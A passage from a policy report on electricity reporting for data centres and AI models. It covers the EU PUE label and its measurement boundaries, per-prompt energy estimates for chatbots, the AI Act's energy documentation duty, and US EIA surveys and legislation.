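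PUE depends partly on where the meter is. Cables and transformers lose some electricity between the uninterruptible power supplies and the racks. If the example site loses 2 GWh there, a meter at the power supplies records 82 GWh for computing, and the PUE is 1.22 instead of 1.25. The 2024 regulation put the meter at the power supplies. Linklaters reports that the July 2026 draft of the label regulation requires measurement at the racks. The law firm expects this to improve PUE values, but under the formula it would worsen them, because the computing figure falls while the total stays the same.

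Fans inside a server count as computing, while fans in the building count as overhead. An operator that lets the server room run warmer saves on cooling, but the server fans spin faster. If the cooling plant uses 3 GWh less and the server fans 3 GWh more, the site still uses 100 GWh and its PUE improves to 1.20. Liquid cooling, which is common in AI data centres, has the opposite effect because servers need fewer fans. If it saved 5 GWh of fan power and added 1 GWh for pumps, the site would use 4 per cent less electricity, but its PUE would worsen to 1.28.

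The rule on power plants that produce both electricity and heat can distort the ratio far more. The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), keeps the 2024 rule. Under that rule, a site that takes 100 GWh of electricity and no heat from a gas plant that is 40 per cent efficient reports 250 GWh if the plant is inside the data centre's boundary. The example site would then have a PUE of 250 ÷ 80 = 3.1 (class G) instead of 1.25 (class B). This gives an operator building its own gas plant a reason to draw the boundary so that it excludes the plant.

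The annexes also let operators subtract the electricity that heat pumps use to raise the temperature of waste heat for reuse. This lowers both the site's reported total energy consumption and its PUE. A site that used 100 GWh, 4 of them in heat pumps, would report 96 GWh and a PUE of 1.20. It makes sense not to penalise operators for heating nearby homes, but the Commission could have adjusted only the PUE.

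Design values can also look better than meter readings. Under the March draft, an operator can get a label for an unfinished data centre by reporting the PUE that it expects after two years of operation. The label then shows "DESIGN" in place of an opening date, and the operator must report measured figures from the first year of operation. A measured figure may cover only part of a year. If a site opens in October, its first report excludes summer, which can lower the PUE, but its half-empty halls will push the PUE up. The label gives the month of opening, so readers can allow for both effects.

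### Who gets a label and what it shows

The label is compulsory for data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, the same threshold as for reporting. Operators of smaller sites and of sites not yet open can take part voluntarily, and sites that exclusively serve defence or civil protection are exempt. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object, until around 21 November 2026, unless one of them asked for more time. Neither appears to have objected.

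The EU database will generate the labels automatically. The first are due by 15 August 2027, based on the returns for 2026, and each is valid for a year. Anyone can look them up.

The drafts give each site one letter for PUE and another for water usage effectiveness (the litres of fresh water it takes in per kilowatt-hour used by its computing equipment), but no overall grade. The scale in the table comes from the March draft. The July draft left it unchanged, according to Linklaters, and the adopted regulation probably does too. The last column places some averages on the scale, and the national and EU figures among them come from the first reporting round.

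| Class | PUE | Water (litres per kWh) | Averages in this class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 1.15 | up to 0.1 | |
| B | above 1.15, up to 1.25 | above 0.1, up to 0.2 | Microsoft (1.17), Ireland (1.18) |
| C | above 1.25, up to 1.35 | above 0.2, up to 0.4 | |
| D | above 1.35, up to 1.5 | above 0.4, up to 0.6 | EU (1.36), Germany (1.39) |
| E | above 1.5, up to 1.7 | above 0.6, up to 0.8 | France (1.55), Greece (1.63) |
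| F | above 1.7, up to 1.9 | above 0.8, up to 1.0 | |
| G | above 1.9 | above 1.0 | |

According to the memorandum to the March draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the Commission based the classes on the first round of returns and on existing laws and standards. It also estimates Europe's average PUE at 1.6, well above the 1.36 in those returns. Perhaps more efficient operators were more likely to report, or errors lowered the reported average. The expected benefits depend on the starting figure. The Commission's example, a reduction from 1.6 to 1.2, would cut a site's consumption by 25 per cent, but a reduction from 1.36 to 1.2 would cut it by only 12 per cent.

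Besides the two letters, the March label gives the site's name, operator, location, type and size category, its sources of renewable energy, and a measure of how hot the local climate is. It also shows whether the site provides services to the grid and is ready to supply waste heat. It does not show electricity consumption or emissions.

Earlier versions of the label included more information. In *EU EED labeling scheme*, the Uptime Institute's comments on a June 2025 draft, Dietrich and Rahkonen (2025) objected that the Commission had not dealt with the confidentiality of total energy use, and noted that readers could work out a site's consumption from its emissions. *EU label and performance value proposals move ahead* (Dietrich, 2025) describes the label that the Commission's consultants proposed that autumn, which showed location-based emissions, annual water use, and both design and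 measured PUE.

According to *Final action on EED rating/label expected on June 10, 2026* (Dietrich, 2026), the fuller label would have needed up to 20 indicators that the database did not collect, and a simpler one was quicker to introduce. This explains why the label omits emissions, but not why it omits consumption, which operators already report. In its memorandum, the Commission instead says it chose the indicators to protect trade and business secrets.

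#### Certificates on the label

The Commission also loosened the rules on guarantees of origin between March and July. The March draft accepted guarantees only from plants less than about ten years old. Where sufficiently detailed guarantees existed, the plant also had to be in the same electricity price zone as the data centre and generate the electricity in the same quarter-hour that the data centre used it. The July draft dropped the time limit for the main figure and accepted guarantees from connected zones. It applied the stricter conditions on timing and new plants to a second figure, which the label shows separately.

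Mereu warns that a data centre running on coal or gas at night could therefore buy a high rating with annual certificates. In the drafts, certificates can change only the renewable percentage shown beside the two letter grades, not the grades themselves. That percentage could still mislead buyers who don't know to look at the stricter figure.

#### Whether operators will care about their grade

Linklaters expects lenders and public buyers to use the labels, and the Commission intends to use them in later legislation. A poor grade could therefore cost an operator money, which would encourage operators to improve their sites, but also to choose measurement boundaries that give them a better grade. Operators expecting a G would also have a reason not to report at all, unless buyers treated unlabelled sites as if they had a G. Dietrich thought it unfair to expose operators who report in full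 while others withhold data as confidential.

### The climate objection

CCIA's *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (2026), a statement from a trade association of technology companies, criticizes the scheme for applying the same criteria in Finland and southern Spain. An explanatory document accompanying the labels will discuss local weather, but it won't change a site's letter grade.

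The complaint has some merit if the letter grade is meant to reward good management, because a Spanish operator cannot change the weather. However, the extra cooling uses more electricity from the Spanish grid, and a climate-adjusted grade would hide that extra use from a company choosing where to build. The effect may also be modest, since the Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact's targets for cool and warm climates are only one class apart, at C and D. The label also gives the climate figure, so readers can compare sites in similar climates.

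CCIA's point about water is better. Evaporative cooling uses less electricity than chillers, so an operator can improve its water grade by using more power. Two separate letter grades at least make this trade-off visible. A single combined score, which the Commission will consider at its first review, would hide it. CCIA goes too far in claiming that the scheme restricts evaporative cooling, because a label does not prohibit it.

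The association also objects that the label's new figure for low-emission energy includes nuclear power but not geothermal energy or battery discharge. Agence Europe's *Sustainability of data centres* reports that the July draft allowed for adding both at the review.

### The planned minimum standards

Minimum standards would prohibit poor performance outright. The Commission's public consultation on them is open until 14 December 2026. According to Mereu, the proposed limits are:

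- a PUE below 1.5 for existing data centres by 2030
- a PUE below 1.3 by design for new data centres, and below 1.4 within three years of operation
- water use of at most 0.4 litres per kWh by 2030
- 100 per cent renewable energy by 2030

Mereu expects the standards to bind from the second quarter of 2027, but ManagEnergy gives that as the date for the Commission's legislative proposal.

The first limit would rule out classes E, F and G for existing sites. Dietrich and Rahkonen estimated that 40 per cent or more of operating floor space, in over 600 data centres, would need refitting or replacement by 2030. The estimate is rough because they extrapolated from the same weak data they criticised the Commission for using, which they thought covered only 20 to 30 per cent of Europe's data-centre space. They did not object to the design limits for new buildings.

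Dietrich later recommended waiting for three years of data, including the returns for 2025. The European Commission's supporting study, described in *Minimum performance standards for EU data centres*, builds on the first two reporting rounds, which have known gaps.

A limit on PUE could also penalise an operator for saving electricity. A site that uses 80 GWh for computing and 32 GWh for overhead has a PUE of 1.4, well within the legal limit. If new servers halved the computing energy and overhead fell by a tenth, as in the earlier example, total consumption would fall by 38 per cent, from 112 GWh to 69 GWh, but the PUE would rise to 1.7, which would break the law. A better standard would let an operator comply by showing a large enough fall in total consumption, which the database already records.

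The renewable requirement has two problems. If annual certificates count towards it, a site that runs on gas at night can comply. If the rule requires exactly 100 per cent renewable energy, almost no site with diesel generators can comply, because operators have to test the generators and, as Dietrich and Rahkonen point out, cannot offset that energy with guarantees of origin.

Under the proposal, the water limit applies everywhere. Dietrich and Rahkonen would confine it to places where water depletion exceeds 25 per cent, so that sites with plentiful water could keep using it to save electricity. This seems sensible because water shortages are local.

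### Measuring work per unit of energy

In *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), the Uptime Institute thought operators would broadly accept the March label, but objected that it "does not address IT infrastructure efficiency". Dietrich and Rahkonen had already argued that the PUE scale should not be titled "energy efficiency", because ISO 50001 uses that term for the work delivered per unit of energy, but the March draft kept the title.

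A measure of work per unit of energy would give the right answer in the first example. The new servers do the same work on 58 GWh instead of 100, so they do 72 per cent more work per kilowatt-hour. But the work is hard to define. A bank's servers process payments, a streaming company's convert video and an AI developer's generate text, and these tasks have no common unit.

One solution is to test each type of server on a standard task and add up the scores, which gives the site's capacity. The measure is then

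work per unit of energy = capacity × average utilisation ÷ energy used.

The Green Grid, an industry group, has published a way to calculate capacity for ordinary servers, and the Uptime Institute has published one for GPU servers and storage. A site with all three kinds of equipment would have three scores that cannot be added together. Results also depend on the test, because an AI chip performs many more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 64-bit ones. A rule would therefore have to specify the number format too.

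Utilisation is also hard to use as a measure of useful work, because a busy server may be doing unnecessary calculations. If a developer rewrites its software to need half the calculations, utilisation might fall from 60 to 30 per cent while the site's energy use falls only from 58 to 40 GWh, because idle servers still draw power. The ratio of utilisation to energy use would then drop by more than a quarter, although users get the same results with less electricity. PUE has the same defect. An AI developer could instead count the words its models generate per kilowatt-hour, but a small model would usually score higher than a large one, even if its answers were worse.

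Two colocation operators told the Uptime Institute that fewer than 5 per cent of their tenants had supplied capacity figures, and that they could not check those they received. If tenants reported instead of the operators, as Dietrich and Rahkonen also recommend, the Commission would have to change the database to link a tenant's equipment to the building.

They also suggested two simpler indicators: the percentage of servers with an average utilisation below 10 per cent, and the percentage with power-saving functions switched on. Reporting would be voluntary at first and compulsory from the 2028 operating year. These indicators are much more promising than a full measure of work. The owner can take both from its management software, an inspector can check a sample, and the first would reveal the idle servers that make a PUE look better. A company could keep its servers above 10 per cent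 by running pointless calculations, but would have to pay for the electricity.

The Commission can add indicators for computing equipment at its first review of the label, due by the end of 2028.

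## Energy and compute figures for individual AI models

The EU's database and label cover data centres, not individual AI models. A separate law, the AI Act, has required developers of new general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption since August 2025, but the documentation goes to regulators. The public has to rely on the few figures that companies volunteer and on outsiders' estimates, most of them for a single question to a chatbot. Maksimov points out that these figures range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours (Wh).

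### Dividing electricity between models

Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, explain how Google, their employer, calculated the electricity used by its Gemini chatbot. They measured power at the servers' power supplies and used Google's job records to find out which machines ran each model, and for how long. They then added cooling and other overheads using each site's PUE, and divided the total by the number of prompts, the messages that users sent. For May 2025 the result was 0.24 Wh for what they call the median text prompt. It would have been lower if they had counted less of the equipment:

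| Equipment counted | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| Accelerators only, in the most efficient tenth of data centres | 0.10 |
| Accelerators only, in all data centres | 0.14 |
| Plus the processors and memory in the same servers | 0.20 |
| Plus idle machines | 0.22 |
| Plus cooling and other overheads | 0.24 |

Google could truthfully have published 0.10 Wh per prompt instead of 0.24 Wh by counting only the accelerators and measuring them at high load, as earlier studies often did. Idle machines add just 0.02 Wh at Google, which moves models between servers as demand changes. A smaller company that keeps spare servers running all night would probably need to add more. The 0.24 Wh figure excludes training, users' devices and the networks that carry the messages.

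Training energy is harder to assign to individual answers, because the developer must decide how many answers to spread it over. Meta publishes more about training than other developers do, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026). For each Llama model, it gives the type of accelerator used, the hours the accelerators ran and the emissions. For Llama 3.3, the location-based emissions were 11,390 tonnes and the market-based emissions were effectively zero. At 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the location-based figure corresponds to about 28 GWh. That adds 0.28 Wh to each answer if it is spread over 100 billion answers, which is more than Google's whole figure for producing one, and 0.03 Wh if it is spread over a trillion. Meta cannot know how many answers Llama produces, because anyone can download the model and run it on their own servers. It would make more sense to report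 training energy as a total, in the year when the training took place.

The electricity figure for training a model depends on whether it includes experiments and failed runs. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of how much AI companies publish, gives two developers' costs. IBM spent about $10 million on its Granite 3 8B model, of which $2 million went on the final pre-training run (the long first stage of training), $4 million on data processing, and the rest on experiments and later training. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, spent about 80 per cent of its budget on the final run. If electricity use followed spending, a figure for the final run alone would include about a fifth of IBM's electricity but four-fifths of Writer's. Spending is only a rough guide to electricity use, particularly for data processing, some of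 which people may do by hand.

Developers also release models in families. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pre-training, treats variants that share documentation as a single entry. If five variants come from one training run and the developer reports the run's full electricity use for each, the same electricity is counted five times.

Other companies run the chip factories, so the electricity used there normally counts towards a developer's emissions but not its electricity use. Elsworth and colleagues put the emissions from hardware at about 0.010 grams of CO2e per prompt, compared with 0.023 grams for the electricity that runs the servers, which makes hardware about 30 per cent of the total. The electricity figure uses a market-based rate of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. At Google's location-based average of 345 grams, it would be 0.083 grams, the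 share of hardware would fall to about 11 per cent, and the total would nearly treble.

### Published figures for a chatbot's answer

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh. He did not say how the figure was calculated or what it covered, so readers cannot tell whether it includes idle servers or cooling, or whether a query is one message or a whole conversation.

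The French developer Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its Mistral Large 2 model in July 2025, prepared with the French environment agency and the consultancy Carbone 4. It reports 1.14 grams of CO2e and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token answer (tokens are words or pieces of words), but gives no energy figure. If all the emissions came from electricity use, they would correspond to 2.8 Wh at the German carbon intensity used earlier for streaming, or 71 Wh at the Swedish one. The energy use would be lower if some of the emissions came from making the hardware.

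In *TokWatt*, a database of 134 published estimates, Bahi (2026) found only three developers that publish per-query figures, Google, OpenAI and Mistral. All other figures come from modelling or from tests on hardware that the researchers controlled. The 3 Wh estimate at the top of the range dates from 2023, when Alex de Vries calculated it from the specifications of older accelerators and assumptions about answer length. Epoch AI, a research group, repeated the calculation in 2025 with newer hardware and got about 0.3 Wh. Microsoft researchers modelled a median of 0.31 Wh.

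Even direct measurements of a model's electricity use can disagree, because test conditions differ. Two measurements of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters gave about 0.3 and 1.7 Wh per prompt. One likely reason is that some benchmarks run one request at a time, while commercial services process many together, which spreads the electricity use across them.

Bahi adjusted the estimates to a common boundary, which includes the whole server and cooling but leaves out idle machines. The 33 estimates for a short answer still ranged from 0.03 to 3.3 Wh. The five that describe the standard version of ChatGPT or Gemini, or a similar large service, fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. A figure of about 0.3 Wh therefore seems reasonable for a short answer from a large commercial service, although only one of the five, Google's, is based on measurements. Of the 132 estimates that give an energy value, 127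 include the accelerators and 94 fully include cooling and other overheads, but only one fully includes idle machines.

### A billion queries a day

The range from 0.24 to 3 Wh matters little to one user but a good deal at scale. For a billion queries a day, the two ends give

0.24 Wh × 1 billion × 365 = 88 GWh a year

3 Wh × 1 billion × 365 = 1,095 GWh a year.

These figures correspond to average draws of 10 and 125 megawatts. The higher one is about a third of the average draw of Microsoft's Boydton site over a year. A company that publishes a figure only for short text answers therefore omits most of what a grid planner wants to know.

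Bahi's reference values for other tasks are much higher:

| Task | Reference value (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Estimates behind the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 7 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 | 3 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 10 |
| Short video | 124 | 4.3–944 | 3 |
| Task given to an AI agent | 150 | 60–290 | 1 |

A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate text, which the user may never see, before it answers. An agent turns one instruction into many calls to the model, and each call processes the growing record of the work again. If people gave agents 100 million tasks a day, a tenth of the number of queries in the example, the agents would use

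150 Wh × 100 million × 365 = 5,475 GWh a year,

or 62 times as much as the queries at 0.24 Wh.

The evidence for the agent figure is weak. It combines one analyst's records of their own use with estimates of the energy per token. Two estimates for a longer coding session, 41 and 600 Wh, differ by a factor of about 15. Even at 60 Wh, the low end of the range for a single task, the 100 million tasks would use 25 times as much electricity as the billion queries. The agent figure matters most for AI's future electricity use, but it has the least evidence because no developer has published a measurement for agents.

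### Why a median hides the heaviest use

Google's 0.24 Wh is the average energy per prompt for one model, not strictly the median of individual prompts. Elsworth and colleagues calculated this average for each model behind the chatbot, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and published the average for the model that served the middle prompt.

Suppose a service answers 60 per cent of prompts with a small model that uses 0.24 Wh on average, 30 per cent with a larger one that uses 1 Wh and 10 per cent with a reasoning model that uses 5 Wh. The published median is 0.24 Wh, but the mean is

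(0.6 × 0.24) + (0.3 × 1) + (0.1 × 5) = 0.94 Wh.

At a billion prompts a day, the service uses about 345 GWh a year, compared with the 88 GWh implied by the median of 0.24 Wh per prompt. If the reasoning model used 10 Wh per prompt, annual consumption would rise to about 527 GWh, but the median would remain 0.24 Wh.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very heavy prompts can distort the mean so much that it no longer describes a typical user. The median is a good choice for readers who want to know how much electricity their own question uses. But a grid planner needs the mean, because total electricity is the mean multiplied by the number of prompts.

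Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled how much typical per-query figures underestimate AI electricity use at Australian universities. They simulated six kinds of request, from ordinary chat to difficult problem-solving, and added the extra calls that agents make. The heaviest 10 per cent of requests used about 60 per cent of the electricity. Multiplying a typical per-query figure by the number of messages that staff and students typed missed about 70 per cent of the electricity at today's level of use, and 93 per cent in a 2030 scenario with many more agents. These percentages are illustrative, because universities cannot see their mix of requests in enough detail and Garland and Heneghan had to choose one themselves. It is much less doubtful that the method underestimates electricity use. In their model, a university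 with 20,000 students uses about 17 MWh a year for AI today, with a plausible range of 3 to 47 MWh. They want providers to disclose energy by type of task so that customers can make better estimates.

Even a correct mean for energy per query can't be used to calculate a model's total electricity use without the number of queries, which developers rarely publish. Elsworth and colleagues divided by Google's prompt count but did not publish the count. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 developers they scored gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Google's figure for the energy used by the median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, yet the company's total electricity use rose by about a third between 2024 and 2025. A reader who saw only the per-prompt figure would expect total use to have fallen.

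A disclosure rule could avoid these problems by requiring developers to report the total electricity used for inference in a year and the number of requests, both split by type of task. Anyone could then calculate the mean electricity per request for each type. An inspector could also check the total, because a developer's models cannot use more electricity than the servers it owns or rents.

### What the AI Act requires

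The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this must include the compute used for training, the training time and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A provider that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the compute.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published figures in 2024 that show how such an estimate works. It had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP and between 570 and 760 MWh to train a model. At the same ratio, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would take

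570 to 760 MWh × (10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 10²³)) = 9,500 to 12,700 MWh.

The ratio depends on the accelerators, so the documentation should state where it came from.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. None of these added duties concerns electricity. The Commission's guidelines use a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. At AI21's ratio, 10²³ FLOP takes roughly 100 MWh, so the documentation duty applies to fairly small models.

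The law firm White & Case notes in its guide *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* that the Commission can also consider energy consumption when it decides whether a model poses systemic risk. The firm expects this to encourage developers to save energy, but it may also encourage them to choose the measurement boundary that gives the lowest figure.

#### The documentation form

Developers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted for the Commission. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained a Model Documentation Form with sections on computing and energy, and the final version of July 2025 kept them. Signatories enter the energy used for training in megawatt-hours and describe how they measured or estimated it. A developer that cannot estimate it because a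 cloud company has not supplied the data can state what is missing. This avoids guesses, but it lets developers that rent their servers leave the figure out.

For inference, the form requires only a benchmark of the compute needed for a stated task on stated hardware. A benchmark would help an official compare two models, but it does not show how much electricity either uses in a year, because it does not include the number of tasks each model performs.

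Lawyers disagree on whether the Act itself covers inference, because Annex XI refers to the energy consumption "of the model" without specifying training or inference. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) found that the Act did not address inference and proposed an interpretation that would include it. It also recommended measuring energy at the server, roughly as Google does. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes the duty as covering both training and operation.

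The Commission has the power to decide how providers should measure energy use. In April and May 2026, it consulted developers for a study of energy use in training and inference. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* links the study to a measurement framework and a possible energy label for AI. Until the Commission adopts a method, each provider can choose its own, so the figures on two providers' forms may differ in what they include.

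#### Who can read it and who is exempt

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers give the documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. National authorities can obtain it through the AI Office. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter set of information, listed in the EU AI Act's *Annex XII*, which includes neither energy nor compute. The public gets a summary of the training data but no information on electricity. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing parts of the form but does not oblige them to.

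Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence do not have to keep this documentation, unless the model poses systemic risk. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The amendments the European Commission proposed after consultations in 2025 mainly concerned other parts of the Act, such as the rules for high-risk systems, and did not remove the energy duty.

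Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not appear to have announced a fine for missing energy documentation. An official can easily see whether a provider has filled in the energy section, but would need server logs from the cloud company or readings from the data-centre operator to check the figure. Providers submit the form only on request, so one that has never been asked may not have completed it, and nobody outside the company would know.

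### How many developers disclose anything

Wan and colleagues score AI developers on 100 questions about what they publish. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. In 2025, the 13 developers averaged 26 per cent on the nine questions about computing and its environmental effects. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on these questions. IBM and Writer received full marks and were the only developers credited with disclosing the energy and compute used in their final training run. Ten of the 13 disclosed nothing about the environmental impact of building their models.

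The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates the decline. The team replaced 55 of the 100 questions and made others stricter, and only seven companies sent in reports, half as many as the year before. AI21 Labs gives clearer evidence of a decline, since it published its training energy in 2024 but not in 2025.

A developer can earn full marks without disclosing a figure, because the team now generally awards the point if the developer says that it lacks the information and names the company that holds it. This is fair to developers that rent their servers, but it means that a rising score could reflect better explanations for missing data as well as better data.

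Cloud companies could supply more of the missing data. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, Amazon's cloud business launched a tool in April 2026 that shows customers their emissions by service and region, but not per token. Google's cloud business breaks emissions down by project, so a developer that ran each model as a separate project could see each model's emissions. Microsoft's tool for cloud customers does not separate AI services from other services. All three companies report emissions, but a developer filling in the EU form needs energy use in megawatt-hours.

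Disclosure is also rare among developers who share their models openly. The website Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found that fewer than 0.2 per cent of them come with any environmental figure. Some of those figures are wrong. The low percentage may make disclosure look worse than it is, because many of the models are probably small modifications of existing ones that took little electricity to make.

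*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of AI models for the German public sector, checked the public documentation of 39 models against the AI Act's criteria and found no information on energy consumption for 33 of them. Models from companies that had signed the Code of Practice, including Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, scored 5.6 per cent on compute and energy, while those from other developers scored 16.7 per cent. The non-signatories include more developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and such developers tend to publish more documentation too.

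Signatories can score low without breaking the Code, because it requires them to give energy figures to the AI Office, not the public. The low scores also do not show that the Code failed to change what companies publish, since many of the 39 models came out before it existed. A fairer test would compare what the same companies publish about models released before and after August 2025. Oddly, the open-source exemption removes the energy duty from some of the developers that already disclose the most.

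## Federal surveys and disclosure bills in the United States

No federal law in the United States requires data-centre operators to publish their electricity use. In 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), a US agency separate from the IEA, proposed a national survey of data centres. A statistical agency like the EIA can compel companies to answer, but it usually promises to publish only totals. Congress could require public reports by passing an environmental law, and Democrats in both houses have introduced a bill that would do so.

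### The Energy Information Administration's survey

The EIA already runs compulsory surveys of power generators and their industrial customers, as Energy Central's *The US Government Will Ask Data Centers How Much Power They Use* notes. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 lets it require companies to answer and provides for fines if they refuse. Its first attempt to use that power on large computing sites failed. In early 2024 it used emergency authority to send a compulsory survey to cryptocurrency miners, whose machines run in a type of data centre. A mining company and a Texas trade association sued, and the agency agreed to stop the survey and destroy the answers.

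That may be why the EIA has moved cautiously since. On 25 March 2026 it launched three voluntary pilot surveys, in Texas, Washington state, and the area covering northern Virginia and Washington DC. It had identified 196 companies with data centres in these places and asked each to report on at least one site (EIA, 2026). It used online questionnaires in the two states and interviews in the Washington DC area. Tristan Abbey, who runs the agency, told a conference in Houston that the pilots would build up a "patchwork quilt" of facts before a main survey, according to Kearney.

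On the day the pilots began, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to the agency to support a mandatory annual survey. EIA (2026) replied on 9 April that the pilots had to be voluntary because they came under a general clearance for testing questionnaires. The pilot questions covered annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, the type, age and floor area of the building, PUE, servers and cooling. To limit the work, the agency asked each company only some of them. A second round would cover at least three more states, and both rounds would finish by 30 September.

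Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the pilots covered only a fraction of the country's data centres. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) found no published results in late November, and the EIA does not appear to have released a response rate. Even a high response rate would show little about total consumption, because a company with 20 sites could choose to report only its most efficient.

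#### The proposed national form

On 27 November 2026 the agency proposed Form EIA-872, an annual survey of every data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. It plans to run the first survey in 2027, using data for 2026. It expects 1,400 returns, which would take companies 12,200 hours and cost them $1,158,268 in total, an average of 8.7 hours and $827 per return.

Design capacity is a better threshold than the EU's installed IT power because it is in the building's plans and does not change when a tenant brings in more servers.

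The estimate of 1,400 returns looks low. The EU has an estimated 2,199 data centres, and about a third of those that reported their size were below 1 MW. If the rest are similar, roughly 1,500 EU sites are above 1 MW, in a market that uses much less electricity than the American one. American sites may be larger, and each campus may file a single return, because the proposed definition also covers campuses whose buildings share power and cooling, according to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. But if the agency's list of sites is incomplete, some operators will never receive a form.

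Companies may not have to answer the new survey. Abbey's April letter referred to a mandatory survey, but the November notice does not commit to one or list the questions. The new form will be part of the agency's statistics on commercial buildings, and the existing survey of those buildings is voluntary for owners. The White House budget office must also approve the form under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Comments close on 26 January 2027, and a second, shorter comment period normally follows. The government cannot penalise anyone for ignoring a form that lacks an approval number, so the agency has good reason not to rush this stage.

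#### What the agency may release

The EIA plans to collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018. That law lets an agency use them only for statistics and makes it a crime for an official to knowingly disclose a company's answers. A pollution inspector could not use the answers as evidence, and a journalist could not obtain them through a freedom-of-information request. These rules are stricter than those of the EU reporting scheme, which lets national authorities read every return from their territory.

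The agency has promised national statistics. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates data centres' electricity use from planned shipments of equipment. Its central figure for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8 per cent of US electricity, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 per cent. A survey would give this model a measured starting point, but it could not show how many servers companies will buy by 2030. The agency should also publish regional totals where enough companies contribute.

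### What utilities will have to report

Electricity utilities could provide regional figures sooner. On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (EconoTimes, *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs*, 2026). The act mainly concerns permits for energy projects, but it also directs the EIA to revise Form EIA-861, the annual return on which utilities report their sales, to include computing loads. According to a fact sheet from Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the bill's sponsors, utilities will report electricity sales to data centres separately (cited in Edwards, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, 2026).

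The requirement that utilities report their electricity sales to data centres is probably the easiest American one to enforce, because utilities already file the form and take its figures from billing meters. The EIA publishes most of the form's figures for each utility. If it does the same with the new figure, the public will see how much electricity each utility sells to data centres. If a small utility serves only one data centre, the figure would be that site's consumption, and the agency might withhold it.

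The return will miss electricity that data centres generate for themselves. If 15 gigawatts of on-site gas, the lower end of the IEA's estimate for 2030, ran at 80 per cent load, it would produce

15 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 = 105 TWh a year.

If most of it were in the United States, that would be about a sixth of the 649 TWh that Smith and colleagues project. Utilities also have to know which customers are data centres, which can be hard because a bank's server room, for example, may share a meter with its offices. Utilities also cannot tell how much of a data centre's electricity goes to AI.

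Grid authorities are compiling lists of large sites. 商傳媒 reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has approved a proposal requiring utilities in PJM, the grid region that covers much of the eastern United States, to register customers of 50 MW or more. The register covers power demand, not annual consumption, but it would give a reporting authority the kind of list that European governments lacked.

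#### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Congress was mainly interested in who pays for new power lines. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary commitment meant to keep the cost of supplying data centres off other customers' bills. TechRadar observed that the pledge gave no real detail on what the signatories would pay for. The White House expanded the pledge in July while Congress worked on turning it into law (Patel, 2026, *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge*).

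The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 in September. It would have directed state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 MW pay for the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats blocked the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The law that Trump signed instead makes eligible computing customers bear all the transmission costs assigned to them, and gives FERC 90 days to propose rules.

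Payment rules do not require companies to publish their electricity use, but regulators need these figures to apply the rules. To divide the cost of a power line, a regulator has to know how much each customer draws at the peak. If only the utility, the customer and the regulator see those figures, households cannot check whether a company that signed the pledge has paid its share.

### A bill for public reports

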